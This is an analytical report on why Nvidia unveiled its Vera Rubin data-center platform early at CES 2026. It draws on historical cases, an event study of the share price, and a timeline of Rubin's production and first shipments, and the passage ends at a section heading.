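Nvidia's January 2026 announcement was unlikely to deter AMD or Google. Both had already designed their chips and signed up customers, and they had known Rubin's main specifications since the previous March. A start-up still looking for investors is a more plausible target. Disclosure can also help a competitor by giving it a figure to beat. By July AMD had raised its own memory bandwidth above the figure Nvidia gave for Rubin at CES, though it may have planned the increase anyway.

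### IBM's Model 91 and Control Data

The best-known case of a company announcing a product early to counter a rival dates from the 1960s. In August 1963, Control Data, a small company from Minneapolis, announced the 6600, the fastest computer of its time. IBM had almost three-quarters of the industry's sales. Its chief, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote a furious memo asking how IBM had lost its lead to a company with "34 people, including the janitor", according to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600’s Five Year Reign*.

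| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1962 | IBM's planners aim to announce a new supercomputer in late 1965 and deliver it in 1967 |
| August 1963 | Control Data announces the 6600 |
| August 1964 | IBM announces the Model 92 |
| September 1964 | Control Data ships the first 6600 |
| November 1964 | IBM announces the Model 91, a version with cheaper memory |
| October 1967 | IBM ships the first Model 91 |
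| July 1968 | IBM withdraws the Model 91 |
| December 1968 | Control Data sues IBM |

These dates come from Smotherman's *IBM Advanced Computing Systems*, a timeline of IBM's supercomputer projects. Many customers held off buying the 6600 after IBM's announcement, and Control Data lost as many as 50 sales, according to Time's report on the lawsuit, *Computers*. Control Data eventually built 94 machines, counting both the 6600 and the related 6700, so 50 lost sales would be about a third of what it might have sold.

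Control Data accused IBM of 37 violations of antitrust law, including "misrepresenting the status and performance" of machines it had announced too early. IBM settled four years later. The Computer History Museum values the settlement, which included a computer services company, at more than $600 million. The museum also says that IBM never shipped its competitor to Control Data's 6600. If the museum means the Model 91, that is wrong, since Smotherman counts 15 of them, four of which IBM kept.

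*Historical Narrative The 1960s* (1980), an exhibit that presents IBM's side in the US government's antitrust case, says that IBM began the project in 1961, well before Control Data announced the 6600. Government laboratories working on nuclear energy, weapons and weather had been pressing IBM for faster machines. The exhibit is partisan, but the timeline supports it on this point.

According to Smotherman, IBM planned in 1962 to announce the machine in late 1965 and deliver it in 1967. It met the delivery date but announced the machine more than a year earlier than planned, after the 6600 had appeared. The design changed a great deal in between, so the planned machine and the finished one are not strictly the same, but competition seems to have moved up the announcement and not the delivery. IBM also chose cheaper memory for the Model 91 to compete more directly with the 6600.

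Nvidia's critics could say the same of Rubin, since Nvidia presented it early without delivering it any earlier. But the wait for Rubin was shorter. IBM's customers waited 35 months from the announcement of the Model 91 to the first shipment. In the example above, a customer that waited that long would make a profit of 11.25 instead of 40. Nvidia asked customers to wait six to 12 months, had working chips in its labs, and announced Rubin only ten weeks earlier than usual.

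Historians can reconstruct IBM's decision because antitrust cases made its internal plans, forecasts and memos public. Nobody outside Nvidia has an equivalent of IBM's 1962 schedule that would show when Nvidia decided to present Rubin at CES.

### The Osborne effect

An announcement that persuades customers to wait for a new product may also stop them from buying the company's current one. This is called the Osborne effect, after Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. *The Osborne Effect*, by gilpress, tells the usual story, in which the founder, Adam Osborne, damaged sales of the Osborne 1 by promoting its successor, the Executive, too soon. The company filed for bankruptcy on 13 September 1983.

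The story is probably a myth. The Henry Ford museum's *The Rise and Fall of the Osborne Computer Corporation* says this "did not actually happen" and points to internal politics instead. In *Osborne Computer's bankruptcy and the Osborne Effect*, the blogger dfarq searched the press of the time and found no mention of the Executive before 18 April 1983, the day after Osborne said his company had announced it. He suspects Osborne invented the explanation to cover up two months without revenue.

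But the effect can be real. The Register's *No Osborne Effect at Osborne* (2005) quotes an account of North Star, another early computer company, which announced a new disk controller before it had any to ship. The controller would double storage capacity at the same price. Sales of the old one "stopped dead", and the company nearly went broke while it rushed to finish the new one.

Nvidia was in a much safer position. JPMorgan's Harlan Sur wrote in the second half of 2025 that customers were waiting "quarters, not months" for Blackwell Ultra, according to Wccftech's *JPMorgan's Big NVIDIA Update*. TweakTown's *Analyst says all 6 of NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin AI chips* reports that, in the same note, he said orders for the next 12 months exceeded what Nvidia could supply.

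Nvidia had more Blackwell orders than it could fill, so it would lose sales only if customers waiting for Rubin cancelled more orders than the excess. Those customers would also give up their places in a long queue and might have to join another for Rubin.

Nvidia's later sales show no sign of an Osborne effect. Its data-center revenue, calculated from the growth rates Blackwood reported, rose from about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to about $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, before Rubin had brought in substantial sales. Some customers may have put off buying Blackwell, but if so, others bought in their place. Customers had also known about Rubin since March 2025, so the CES speech can't have persuaded many more of them to wait.

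The same shortage made keeping customers less urgent, since others in the queue would have replaced any that went to Google. Nvidia therefore had little to lose by announcing in early 2026, but also little to gain in immediate sales. Any gain would have come later, when supply caught up with demand, or in the 2027 orders that Bajarin says customers were already discussing.

### Rumors that Rubin was late

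Reports that Rubin would be delayed were circulating well before CES. Nvidia denied them in the second half of 2025 at an investor meeting that Sur attended, and said that all six chips had reached the final stages before production at TSMC. Doubts evidently persisted, since Kawa quotes Sur as writing after Huang's speech that the news of full production should be seen as "putting to rest recent concerns about potential delays".

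This explanation fits the content of the presentation better than the others. Rubin's name, delivery date and main specifications were already public, and Morgan Stanley's Joseph Moore conceded that specifications and timelines "haven't changed". The new information was Rubin's production status. Nvidia also told analysts how much easier Rubin was to assemble than Blackwell and showed them a video of the first rack being deployed, as one would expect if it wanted to reassure people worried about manufacturing.

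TrendForce reported that month that HBM4 production was delayed, so there was some reason to worry. If Nvidia had waited until GTC to answer a delay rumor, the rumor would have had ten more weeks to spread.

Nvidia had already denied the rumor without a keynote, which weakens this explanation. Sur also described only the speech's effect on investors and did not claim to know its purpose. That effect did not last. Huang later had to call new reports of a delay "not true", according to Webull's *Jensen Huang Denied Delay Reports for Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI Systems*. Nvidia announced full production a second time at the Computex trade show, which GamesBeat covered in *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

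### Time for suppliers and builders to prepare

Bajarin wrote that the launch surprised many people but made sense if one counted back nine months from when the product would be ready. Nvidia's partners were testing the hardware, and other companies were preparing for the second half of the year. By Nvidia's count, production involved hundreds of suppliers and more than 350 factories in 30 countries when it ramped up later in 2026.

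A factory that makes trays or cooling parts for a rack needs exact drawings long before the public sees the product, so most of these companies could not have relied on a speech. Nvidia can supply the drawings confidentially. Data-center builders had known the rack's basic design since March 2025.

A public announcement does more for companies that Nvidia doesn't deal with directly. Two parts of the January presentation depended on such companies. Nvidia introduced a new kind of storage for the working memory of AI models and wanted established storage companies to build products around it. Huang also said Rubin's gains relied on a proprietary kind of data, presumably the NVFP4 number format, and RTÉ reports that Nvidia hoped the wider industry would adopt it. Developers who want to use the format have to adapt and test their models, so an extra ten weeks helps them. It also helps Nvidia,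 because models adapted to its format are harder to move to another company's chips.

By Bajarin's count, waiting for GTC would have reduced the preparation time from nine months to less than seven. Losing those weeks would have mattered, but GTC is the event that developers and partners attend. If preparation was the main aim, Nvidia gave up its best audience to gain the extra time.

### A keynote without a gaming GPU

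CES is a consumer show, and Nvidia had usually brought something for gamers. In 2026 it announced no new gaming GPU there for the first time in five years, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Sweeps CES 2026 with “Vera Rubin”* (2026). ChannelNews' *CES 2026* (2026) remarked that the keynote left gamers waiting. Huang had a 90-minute slot and needed a main subject.

The missing gaming product explains why Nvidia chose this particular CES, which the other explanations do not. Customers can defect and rumors can spread in any year, but the missing product was specific to 2026. Nvidia did not necessarily turn to Rubin for lack of anything else, since Huang also presented software for self-driving cars, robotics and open AI models, and could have given them more time. Nvidia may just as well have decided on a data-center keynote first, and cared less about the missing gaming product as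 a result.

### Where the evidence runs out

Holding customers and answering rumors are especially hard to tell apart as motives. In the wait-or-buy example, a rumor of delay lowers the customer's confidence in the six-month date, and if that confidence falls below two in three, the customer orders from the rival. A convincing denial both keeps the order and reassures investors, so no one can tell from a record of the speech which mattered more to Nvidia.

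Knowing when Nvidia decided to unveil Rubin at CES would help explain why it did so. If it decided in the summer of 2025, it cannot have been reacting to the November reports that Meta might buy Google's TPUs. If it changed its plans in December, competition becomes a much stronger explanation. But a late change could also have been a response to the delay rumors, so the date might not be enough without knowing what discussion led to the decision.

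CES in January 2027 will partly test these explanations. If Nvidia announces a new gaming GPU there and still gives the details of its next data-center platform, the lack of a new gaming GPU in 2026 will look like a minor reason for unveiling Vera Rubin early. If Nvidia goes back to saving those details for GTC, something particular to January 2026 probably mattered, whether that was the rumors, the competition or the lack of a gaming GPU.

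## Why Nvidia's share price barely moved

Investors could trade on Huang's speech within minutes, so Nvidia's share price gives some indication of how much of it was news to them. Gene Munster, co-founder of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, wrote on the evening of 5 January that the keynote had ended at 5:30 p.m. New York time and that the shares were flat in after-hours trading (Munster, 2026). The stock exchange had closed at 4 p.m., so 6 January was the first full trading day after the speech.

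| Date | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 (record) | $207.04 | +3.0% |
| 5 January 2026 | $188.12 | −0.4% |
| 6 January 2026 | $187.24 | −0.5% |
| 7 January 2026 | $189.11 | +1.0% |
| 8 January 2026 | $185.04 | −2.2% |

Nvidia's shares fell 0.47% on 6 January, based on closing prices from TensorWave Stock Dashboard's *NVIDIA Corporation*, though The Daily Upside's *Does Anyone Care About Nvidia’s CES Breakthroughs?* gave the fall as 0.4%. They ended the day 9.6% below their October record, which is listed in Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Stock Price History*.

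Nvidia's shares rose about 2% early on 6 January but had lost most of that gain by the middle of the session, according to Invezz's *Why Nvidia stock is seesawing after Huang's CES speech*.

### How an event study works

A share can fall on good news if the whole market is falling, or rise on bad news if the market is rising. Economists use an event study to remove the market's part. They look at a period before the event to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, and then calculate:

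expected return = *a* + *b* × the market's return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

*b*, called beta, is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. *a* is the share's average daily drift, which is close enough to zero to ignore for a single day. The last step is to compare the abnormal return with the standard deviation of the share's daily returns, a measure of how much it normally swings. Economists usually take an abnormal return seriously if it exceeds about two standard deviations, which happens by chance on roughly one day in 20.

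*Wall Street reaches more records on gains by big tech firms* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 0.62% to a record 6,944.82 on 6 January. TensorWave's page lists Nvidia's beta, a measure of how much a stock tends to move with the market, as 2.38.

expected return = 2.38 × 0.62% = 1.48%

abnormal return = −0.47% − 1.48% = −1.95%

Nvidia's stock therefore did about 2% worse than you would expect from its usual relationship to the market, which is still an ordinary day for the stock. Over the 38 trading days before 6 January, its daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.2%, and it rose or fell by more than 2% on 13 of those days.

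The beta in this calculation dates from April 2026, so it partly reflects trading after the speech. A proper study would use only data from before it. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. *Stock Market Update* (2026), a daily report from Briefing.com, gives the day's gain for two narrower groups of stocks.

| Benchmark on 6 January | Assumed beta | Expected return | Abnormal return | In standard deviations |
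|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, up 0.62% | 2.38 | +1.5% | −2.0% | 0.9 |
| S&P 500, up 0.62% | 1.5 | +0.9% | −1.4% | 0.6 |
| Fund of very large growth companies, up 0.3% | 2 | +0.6% | −1.1% | 0.5 |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index, up 2.8% | 1 | +2.8% | −3.3% | 1.5 |

Strictly, these results should be compared with the standard deviation of Nvidia's abnormal returns, which is smaller than 2.2% because part of the stock's daily movement comes from the market. If the market accounted for half the variance, that standard deviation would be about 1.6%. The first three results would still be unremarkable, but the fourth would reach about two standard deviations, so Nvidia had a noticeably poor day compared with other chip companies. However, some of those companies rose because of what Huang said, so they are a bad guide to how Nvidia would have traded if he had said nothing.

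A one-day event study of such a volatile share can only detect very large effects. Google Finance's *NVIDIA Corp* lists a market value of $4.44 trillion at a price of $182.78, which implies a value of about $4.57 trillion before the speech. Two standard deviations of the share's daily movement come to between $140 billion and $200 billion, depending on how volatility is measured. Investors could have decided that the speech raised or lowered Nvidia's value by $50 billion, and nobody could detect the change from the closing price.

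The study also measures how much the news surprised investors, not how much it matters. Suppose investors think Nvidia's shares are worth $190 if Rubin arrives on time and $170 if it is late, and they put the chance of an on-time arrival at 90%. They will pay $188. When Huang convinces them that Rubin is on time, the price rises to $190, a gain of only 1.1%, even though the difference between on time and late is worth $20 a share. If they had put the chance at 50%, they would have paid $180, and the same news would have raised the price by 5.6%.

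### News that investors already had

Morgan Stanley's Joseph Moore conceded that most of the presentation was not new, though he expected investors to welcome the greater confidence in Rubin. The shares hardly moved when Nvidia confirmed full production, probably because most investors either had not believed the delay rumors or were waiting for deliveries before changing their minds.

Munster gave a different reason, saying he was disappointed that Huang made no direct comment on demand, though he told his readers not to "read into it". Otto (2026), in *Nvidia at CES 2026*, also noticed that Huang's focus had changed. At a conference in Washington in October 2025, Huang had talked about a surge in expected demand, with $500 billion in future sales, but at CES he concentrated on making data centers cheaper to run.

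Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, did discuss demand elsewhere that week. She told a JPMorgan event on 6 January that the revenue forecast "has definitely gotten larger" since October, The Daily Upside reports. She spoke during the week's busiest stretch of Nvidia news, and the shares still closed lower, which counts against Munster's explanation. However, she gave no new figure for the forecast.

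Investors' responses to Huang's other speeches suggest that a number would have helped.

| Speech | First trading day affected | Close before | Close after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES 2025 | 7 January 2025 | $149.43 | $140.14 | −6.2% |
| Washington conference | 28 October 2025 | $191.49 | $201.03 | +5.0% |
| CES 2026 | 6 January 2026 | $188.12 | $187.24 | −0.5% |
| GTC 2026 | 16 March 2026 | $180.25 | $183.22 | +1.6% |

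These returns are not adjusted for the market. The only large rise followed the $500 billion figure. It was about two and a half times the share's normal daily swing that autumn, and another 3% rise the next day took the price to its record. The shares fell about 3% at GTC in March 2025, where Huang gave Rubin's main specifications for the first time.

The fall after CES 2025 was much larger than any in 2026. The shares had closed at a record just before Huang spoke. StatMuse's *nvidia stock price on in january 2025* (2025) shows that they opened 2.4% higher the next morning, at $153.03, and then fell below that close. 鲍 quotes Cody Acree, an analyst at the investment bank Benchmark, as saying that many investors had hoped to hear more about Blackwell's progress and about Rubin, which Huang did not mention.

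A year later Huang described Rubin and its manufacturing in full, which Acree had found lacking in the earlier speech, and the shares did not fall much. They were also well below their record this time, so investors had less optimism to lose. Two speeches are too few to show which difference mattered more.

At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia announced the Groq accelerator and the rest of the seven-chip platform. Stock Alarm's *historical prices* show that the shares reached $188.88 during trading on 16 March, 4.8% above the previous close, but finished the day up 1.6%. They fell 0.7% the next day. That is also within the normal range, even though GTC had new products that CES lacked.

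### Worry about competition and AI spending

Invezz attributed the weakness in Nvidia's shares to doubts about whether AI spending could last and to competition from AMD, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon. It also mentioned concern that Nvidia's investments in its own customers might be propping up demand.

There is good evidence that investors had become more cautious since the summer. Otto reports that analysts' average forecast for Nvidia's earnings in the year to January 2027 had risen from $6.10 a share in August to $7.67. The shares traded at around $180 in late August, or about 30 times the forecast, but at about 25 times the forecast on 5 January. Profits should normally be worth slightly more when they are four months closer, so the lower multiple means that investors trusted the forecasts less, expected slower growth afterwards, or wanted a bigger return for the risk.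 The November fall in the shares over Google's chips was part of this shift towards caution.

But the share price on 5 January already reflected the worries investors had that day. Competition could explain the price on 6 January only if it looked worse to investors than it had the day before. The obvious candidate is AMD, which showed its Helios rack within a few hours of Nvidia's keynote. If investors had concluded that Helios would take orders from Rubin, AMD's shares should have risen. They fell 3.0%, according to Finviz, and Alphabet's fell a little under 1%. Amazon's rose 3.4%, but Amazon is also a retailer and the largest cloud company, so its chips are only one possible reason.

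The fall in AMD's shares makes it hard to argue that Nvidia's price barely moved because worries about competition from AMD offset good news about Rubin. It doesn't prove that Rubin came out ahead of Helios, since Helios was also already known and AMD's investors may have hoped for more.

Malik (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia CES Key Note Disappoints Gene Munster*, counted 60 out of 64 stock analysts who recommended buying Nvidia, with an average price target of $253.54, 35% above the market price. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities expected the company's value to pass $5 trillion soon and thought it could reach $6 trillion. Because nearly every analyst recommended the share, investors could learn little from the recommendations.

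Analysts underestimated Nvidia's sales and overestimated its share price, because investors continued to pay less for each dollar of profit. Munster expected revenue to grow by more than 65% in 2026 and put the consensus at 50%. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. But by 23 October the shares were up only 13.4% for the year, according to Total Real Returns, and 11.8% below a high reached on 6 October. That high works out at roughly $240, still below the average target from January.

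### Money moving into other stocks

The Daily Upside called the muted response a sign of "market rotation", meaning investors were selling the shares that had led the market and buying others. Much of the day's trading fits this explanation. Shares in roughly three in four S&P 500 companies rose, and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, gained 1.4%, more than twice as much as the S&P 500. CME Group (2026) described a rally spreading from the biggest technology companies to cheaper shares and those that depend on the state of the economy.

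The pattern lasted through January, when the Russell 2000 rose 5.3%, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 rises 1.4% in January; small-cap stocks outperform* (2026).

Rotation explains Nvidia's small move less well than it explains why small companies did better than large ones. Microsoft, also one of the world's largest companies, rose 1.2% on 6 January. Nvidia's shares gained 2.5% over January, more than the S&P 500, so investors were not steadily abandoning them. The biggest gains in the S&P 500 on 6 January went to companies that sell storage for AI data centers, so investors did not turn away from AI that day either.

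Of the three explanations, the one that the announcement was old news needs the fewest assumptions. It accounts for both the flat after-hours price and the next day's close without requiring two separate forces to cancel out. Rotation may have lowered the price somewhat on 6 January, but the effect would be measurable only if it were several times larger than the stock's normal daily fluctuations.

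### Storage and cooling companies

Investors were certainly paying attention to Huang, because other companies' shares moved by far more than Nvidia's.

| Company | Business | Change on 6 January |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Flash memory | +27.6% |
| Western Digital | Hard drives | +16.8% |
| Seagate | Hard drives | +14.0% |
| Micron | Memory chips | +10.0% |
| Trane Technologies | Cooling equipment | −2% |
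| Johnson Controls | Cooling and building equipment | −6% |
| Modine Manufacturing | Cooling equipment | −7% |

An event study would clearly show that Sandisk's gain was abnormal. Even if the stock had a beta of 3, the market would account for less than two percentage points of the gain. If its normal daily swing were three times Nvidia's, the rest of the gain would still be about four standard deviations.

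Huang had called storage for AI a "completely underserved" market, according to The Daily Upside. Sherwood News' *Very cool, Nvidia* (2026) quotes him as saying "completely unserved", a stronger claim. He was describing the Rubin platform's new storage layer, which uses flash drives to hold models' working memory. JPMorgan's Harlan Sur called this a new market for Nvidia too. The Standard's *Chip stocks jump on AI optimism; Dow ends at record high* (2026) also connects the storage rally to the details Huang gave about the new layer.

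Briefing.com's report instead links the strength in memory companies' shares to Microchip Technology, which mainly makes small control chips and had sharply raised its sales forecast. The news may have improved the mood among chip investors, but Microchip's own shares rose only 11.7%, so it would be odd for its forecast to lift Sandisk's by more than twice as much.

Huang's remark applies best to Sandisk, because it makes flash memory. Western Digital has sold mostly hard drives since it spun off Sandisk in February 2025, and hard drives are too slow for a model's working memory. Investors who bought Western Digital and Seagate on the same news were either betting on AI storage in general or buying every storage stock without asking which product Rubin would use. Sandisk's shares had already risen several-fold since the spin-off, so investors were quick to buy storage stocks.

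Nvidia's size also matters. An extra $2 billion in yearly sales would be less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year, but 25% of revenue for a storage company with sales of $8 billion. The new layer of storage could therefore matter much less to Nvidia's shareholders than to a supplier's.

Cooling companies' shares fell because Huang said that data centers won't need water chillers for Rubin. He said that it uses twice as much power as the previous generation but that water at 45 °C can cool it. A chiller is essentially a large refrigerator that cools water before it goes to the machines. Outdoor air is colder than 45 °C nearly everywhere, so operators can cool the water with fans and radiators instead. Operators still have to buy pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, and buildings with older equipment may still need chillers. Johnson Controls and Trane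 also cool offices, hospitals and factories, which do not depend on Rubin.

Before the speech, shareholders in chiller makers might reasonably have assumed that hotter chips would mean more chillers. Huang told them that Nvidia, the largest buyer of AI cooling capacity, was designing its machines to run without chillers. Nvidia's own investors had known Rubin's speed, memory and delivery date for almost ten months, but those figures did not reveal the water temperature, and the earlier presentation had not included the new storage layer.

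His announcements about self-driving cars had similar effects. Tesla's shares fell 4.1% after Nvidia introduced Alpamayo, a family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles, while Uber's rose 6% and those of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, rose 10.5%. Analysts did not necessarily expect Tesla's shares to fall, and Ives had called Alpamayo an incremental positive for the company.

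## What "full production" meant and when Rubin shipped

Rubin's production status was the main news in Huang's speech, but "full production" has no standard definition in the chip industry, and Nvidia did not define it. A data-center chip takes many months to go from a finished design to running in a data center, and a company could start saying it is in full production at several points during that time.

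### From a finished design to a working data center

When engineers finish a chip design, they send it to a manufacturer, in Rubin's case TSMC. The manufacturer makes a set of masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuits, and builds the chips layer by layer on silicon wafers. On the newest processes this takes several months. The first finished chips go to the designer's laboratory for "bring-up", in which engineers switch them on, run programs and look for faults. Fixing a serious fault can require new masks and another long wait. In 2024 Nvidia had to change a mask for Blackwell because too many of the chips came out faulty.

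If the chips work, the manufacturer makes small batches for further tests and then raises its output. It also has to package each GPU, which means mounting the silicon and the stacks of HBM side by side on a common base. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks, and one bad stack can spoil the whole package:

share of good packages = (chance that one stack works)⁸

If each memory stack has a 99% chance of working after assembly, all eight work in 92% of packages. At 97%, the share drops to 78%. This is why Nvidia tests each memory maker's product at length before approving, or "qualifying", the supplier.

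Server makers then build the GPUs into trays and the trays into racks. Customers usually receive samples first and full trial racks later, so they can check their software, power supply and cooling before large deliveries begin. These stages overlap because waiting for every test to finish before ordering more wafers would add months. The chip company instead orders early and accepts that it may have to scrap some chips.

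| Stage | When Rubin reached it |
|---|---|
| First GPUs in Nvidia's laboratory | By early November 2025 |
| All six chips back, systems in bring-up | By 5 January 2026 |
| First samples sent to customers | February 2026 |
| Three memory makers qualified | By 5 June 2026 |
| First racks running at cloud companies | By July 2026 |
| Production shipments | Between late July and 25 October 2026 |

### Where Rubin stood in January

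Engineers were still bringing up Rubin systems in Nvidia's laboratories at the time of CES, ServeTheHome reported. Nvidia first sent samples to customers the week of its February earnings call, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. 3DTested expected deployment in the second half of 2026 or early 2027.

TSMC was probably making the chips in quantity by then. In November 2025 Wccftech, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Huang had said during a visit to TSMC that Rubin was entering the production line. Days earlier, he had said the first Rubin GPUs had reached Nvidia's labs.

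Nvidia had promised products for the second half of 2026, so it needed TSMC to begin volume production of the silicon around the time of CES to stay on schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that processing a wafer takes four months, packaging and testing the chips takes six weeks, and building and testing racks takes another six. A wafer that TSMC started on 5 January would then leave the factory as part of a rack in late July.

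Finished Rubin GPUs also need HBM4 memory, which TrendForce expected memory makers to begin mass-producing only around the end of March. Nvidia denied that HBM4 had been delayed, according to Tom's Hardware. If TrendForce was right, Nvidia could have had only a limited number of complete Rubin GPUs in January, no matter how much silicon TSMC had made.

Some journalists confused chip production with product availability. In *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, published by Wccftech, Zuhair wrote that full production had come almost two quarters earlier than anticipated. But he was comparing it with the second-half date for products that customers could buy, and "full production" in January can only have described chips. Kampman avoided this mistake in Tom's Hardware, reporting that Nvidia expected volume production of the NVL72 rack in the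 second half of 2026, as it had projected before.

### Nvidia's statements from January to November

Nvidia announced full production several times in 2026, in slightly different words.

| Date | Nvidia's description | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Rubin "is in full production" | Products from partners in the second half of 2026 |
| 16 March | Seven chips "now in full production" | Products from partners starting in the second half |
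| 31 May | The platform "is ramping into full production" | Production shipments to begin in the fall |
| 21 July | Vera Rubin "is ramping into full production" | First racks running at cloud companies |
| 17 November | The NVL72 "has shipped" | Under way |

A platform already in full production in January could not still have been ramping up to it in May and July. GamesBeat noted the repetition by ending its headline on the May announcement with "again".

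The statements are consistent only if they describe different things. In March, Nvidia used "full production" to refer to chips. In May, it applied the phrase to the platform and said that Taiwan's server makers were manufacturing complete systems at scale. In January, however, Nvidia wrote only that "NVIDIA Rubin" was in full production, and the press release used the name Rubin for the whole platform, including racks, so readers had no reason to think it meant just the chips. The January wording was defensible if it referred to TSMC's work, but it was misleading about the product.

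Nvidia's delivery date changed much less than its wording. In January and March, Nvidia said Rubin would ship in the second half of 2026, and in May it narrowed this to the fall. The fall date ruled out large deliveries at the start of the half-year but was still within the original window.

### Cable-free trays

Nvidia's customers had a particular reason to worry about racks rather than chips, because a loose connector or faulty link in an NVL72 can interrupt a job running on all 72 GPUs. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) for SemiAnalysis, reports that the copper backplane connecting the GPUs in the original Blackwell rack had many reliability problems as production increased.

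Nvidia removed the cables, hoses and fans from Rubin's compute trays, the drawers that hold the processors. Parts plug directly into one another, which saves time and leaves fewer connections for a worker to get wrong. Published figures for the time saved differ.

| Source | Blackwell | Rubin | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's January press release | Not given | Not given | Up to 18 times |
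| ServeTheHome, January | 100 minutes | 6 minutes | 17 times |
| Bajarin, January | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 times |
| Nvidia, July | "Hours" | 1 minute | Not given |

ServeTheHome gives its figures as the time to assemble a whole rack, which is almost certainly a mistake. A rack has 18 compute trays, so six minutes for all of them would leave 20 seconds for each. Nvidia specified in July that its one-minute figure was for a compute tray, and the other times also make sense per tray. Assembling 18 trays would take 30 hours of work at 100 minutes each, and less than two hours at six minutes each.

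The January figures then agree reasonably well. Dividing 100 minutes by 18 gives about five and a half minutes, which someone could round to five or six. Bajarin's two-hour figure for Blackwell is probably rounded up. The one-minute figure may reflect later improvements or cover fewer steps. All of these numbers come from Nvidia, and nobody outside the company appears to have timed the work.

"Cable-free" also applies only to the trays. Vera Rubin still links its trays with a copper backplane, the part that caused trouble in Blackwell. Nvidia had worked hard to fix it by then, and Ibarra and colleagues expected Rubin production to rise much faster as a result. They also point out that Rubin can run Blackwell's most performance-critical programs, whereas engineers had to rewrite such programs from scratch when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Engineers will still have to tune them to get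 the best speed out of Rubin.

### Problems with memory, packaging and cooling

Memory was the best-documented problem. According to Tom's Hardware, all three large HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, reportedly had to redesign their HBM4 to meet Nvidia's higher requirements. Tom's Hardware also suggested that Nvidia delayed Rubin partly to keep selling Blackwell for longer.

According to the investor site Parameter, Huang said on 5 June that Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung had all qualified to supply HBM4 for Rubin. SemiAnalysis had been too pessimistic early in the year, when it thought Micron was so far behind that it was effectively out of contention. Analysts still expected SK Hynix to supply 60 to 70% of Rubin's HBM4 and Samsung 25 to 30%, which leaves Micron at most 15%.

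Nvidia also ended up with slower memory than it had wanted, at 2.4 terabytes per second for each stack, although Micron had announced stacks capable of up to 2.8, according to Wccftech. Settling for a lower speed may have helped Nvidia get enough memory, because a larger share of each supplier's stacks could meet the requirement.

In April 2026 TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's GPU shipments that year from 29% to 22%. According to Network World (2026), TrendForce made the cut because Nvidia still had to validate HBM4, move to the new ConnectX-9 network card, manage much higher power consumption and optimize more advanced liquid cooling. TrendForce described a slower start but did not say that Rubin would ship later than the second half of the year.

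Wccftech also reported rumors of low yields, warping packages and a redesigned heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat away from the chip. Warping is plausible in a package this large because its materials expand by different amounts as they heat up. But the report relies on unnamed sources and also covers Rubin Ultra, the planned successor, so it is hard to tell how much applied to the product that shipped. Nvidia has not described how it dealt with any such faults, but they did not delay deliveries past the promised half-year.

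### The first racks and the first $20 billion

By July 2026, the cloud companies CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius had Vera Rubin racks running, but these early deployments were small. Nebius had just received its first rack, at a site in Finland, and CoreWeave tested a pre-production engineering sample built by Dell. The London start-up Ineffable Intelligence was already a customer of Google Cloud's first Rubin service and was testing its systems there.

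In January Nvidia had named eight cloud companies that would be among the first to offer Rubin in 2026. The five above were on that list, along with AWS, Lambda and Nscale. Blackwood still gives the same five names in November. The other three may have had racks that Nvidia did not mention, and they had until the end of December to offer Rubin on the schedule Nvidia gave in January.

Nvidia began production shipments of Rubin during its financial quarter from 27 July to 25 October. In August the company forecast about $20 billion of Rubin sales for that quarter, or 20% of its data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shilov reports that sales reached $20 billion. This was about 19% of data-center revenue, because total data-center revenue was higher than expected.

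Nvidia did not publish the number of racks or their average price. At an assumed price of $5 million per rack, $20 billion would pay for 4,000 racks with 288,000 GPUs. At an assumed $8 million, it would pay for 2,500 racks with 180,000 GPUs. Some of the revenue may have come from other parts of the platform. Nvidia records a sale when it hands hardware to the buyer, often a server maker, so some of this equipment was probably still awaiting assembly or installation in October.

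Nvidia called Rubin's production ramp the fastest in its history, and in dollars it clearly was. Blackwell, whose ramp Nvidia also called its fastest at the time, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, its first quarter of large sales. But that $11 billion was about 31% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was much smaller then, so Rubin replaced its predecessor more slowly.

Even TrendForce's reduced forecast of 22% may have been too high. Rubin had no substantial sales in the first half of Nvidia's financial year, so to account for 22% of data-center revenue over the whole year, it would have to bring in more than half of that revenue in the quarter to January 2027. TrendForce's forecast is for GPU units, and because Rubin GPUs cost more than Blackwell's, 22% of units would require more than 22% of revenue. However, TrendForce may count chips at an earlier stage than Nvidia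 does in its accounts.

Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November 2026, said Rubin was "off to an explosive start" (Nvidia). *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, above the $125.1 billion that analysts expected. Kress also raised the growth forecast for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Nvidia is unlikely to have done so if it was having serious trouble building Rubin racks.

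### Measured speed and cost

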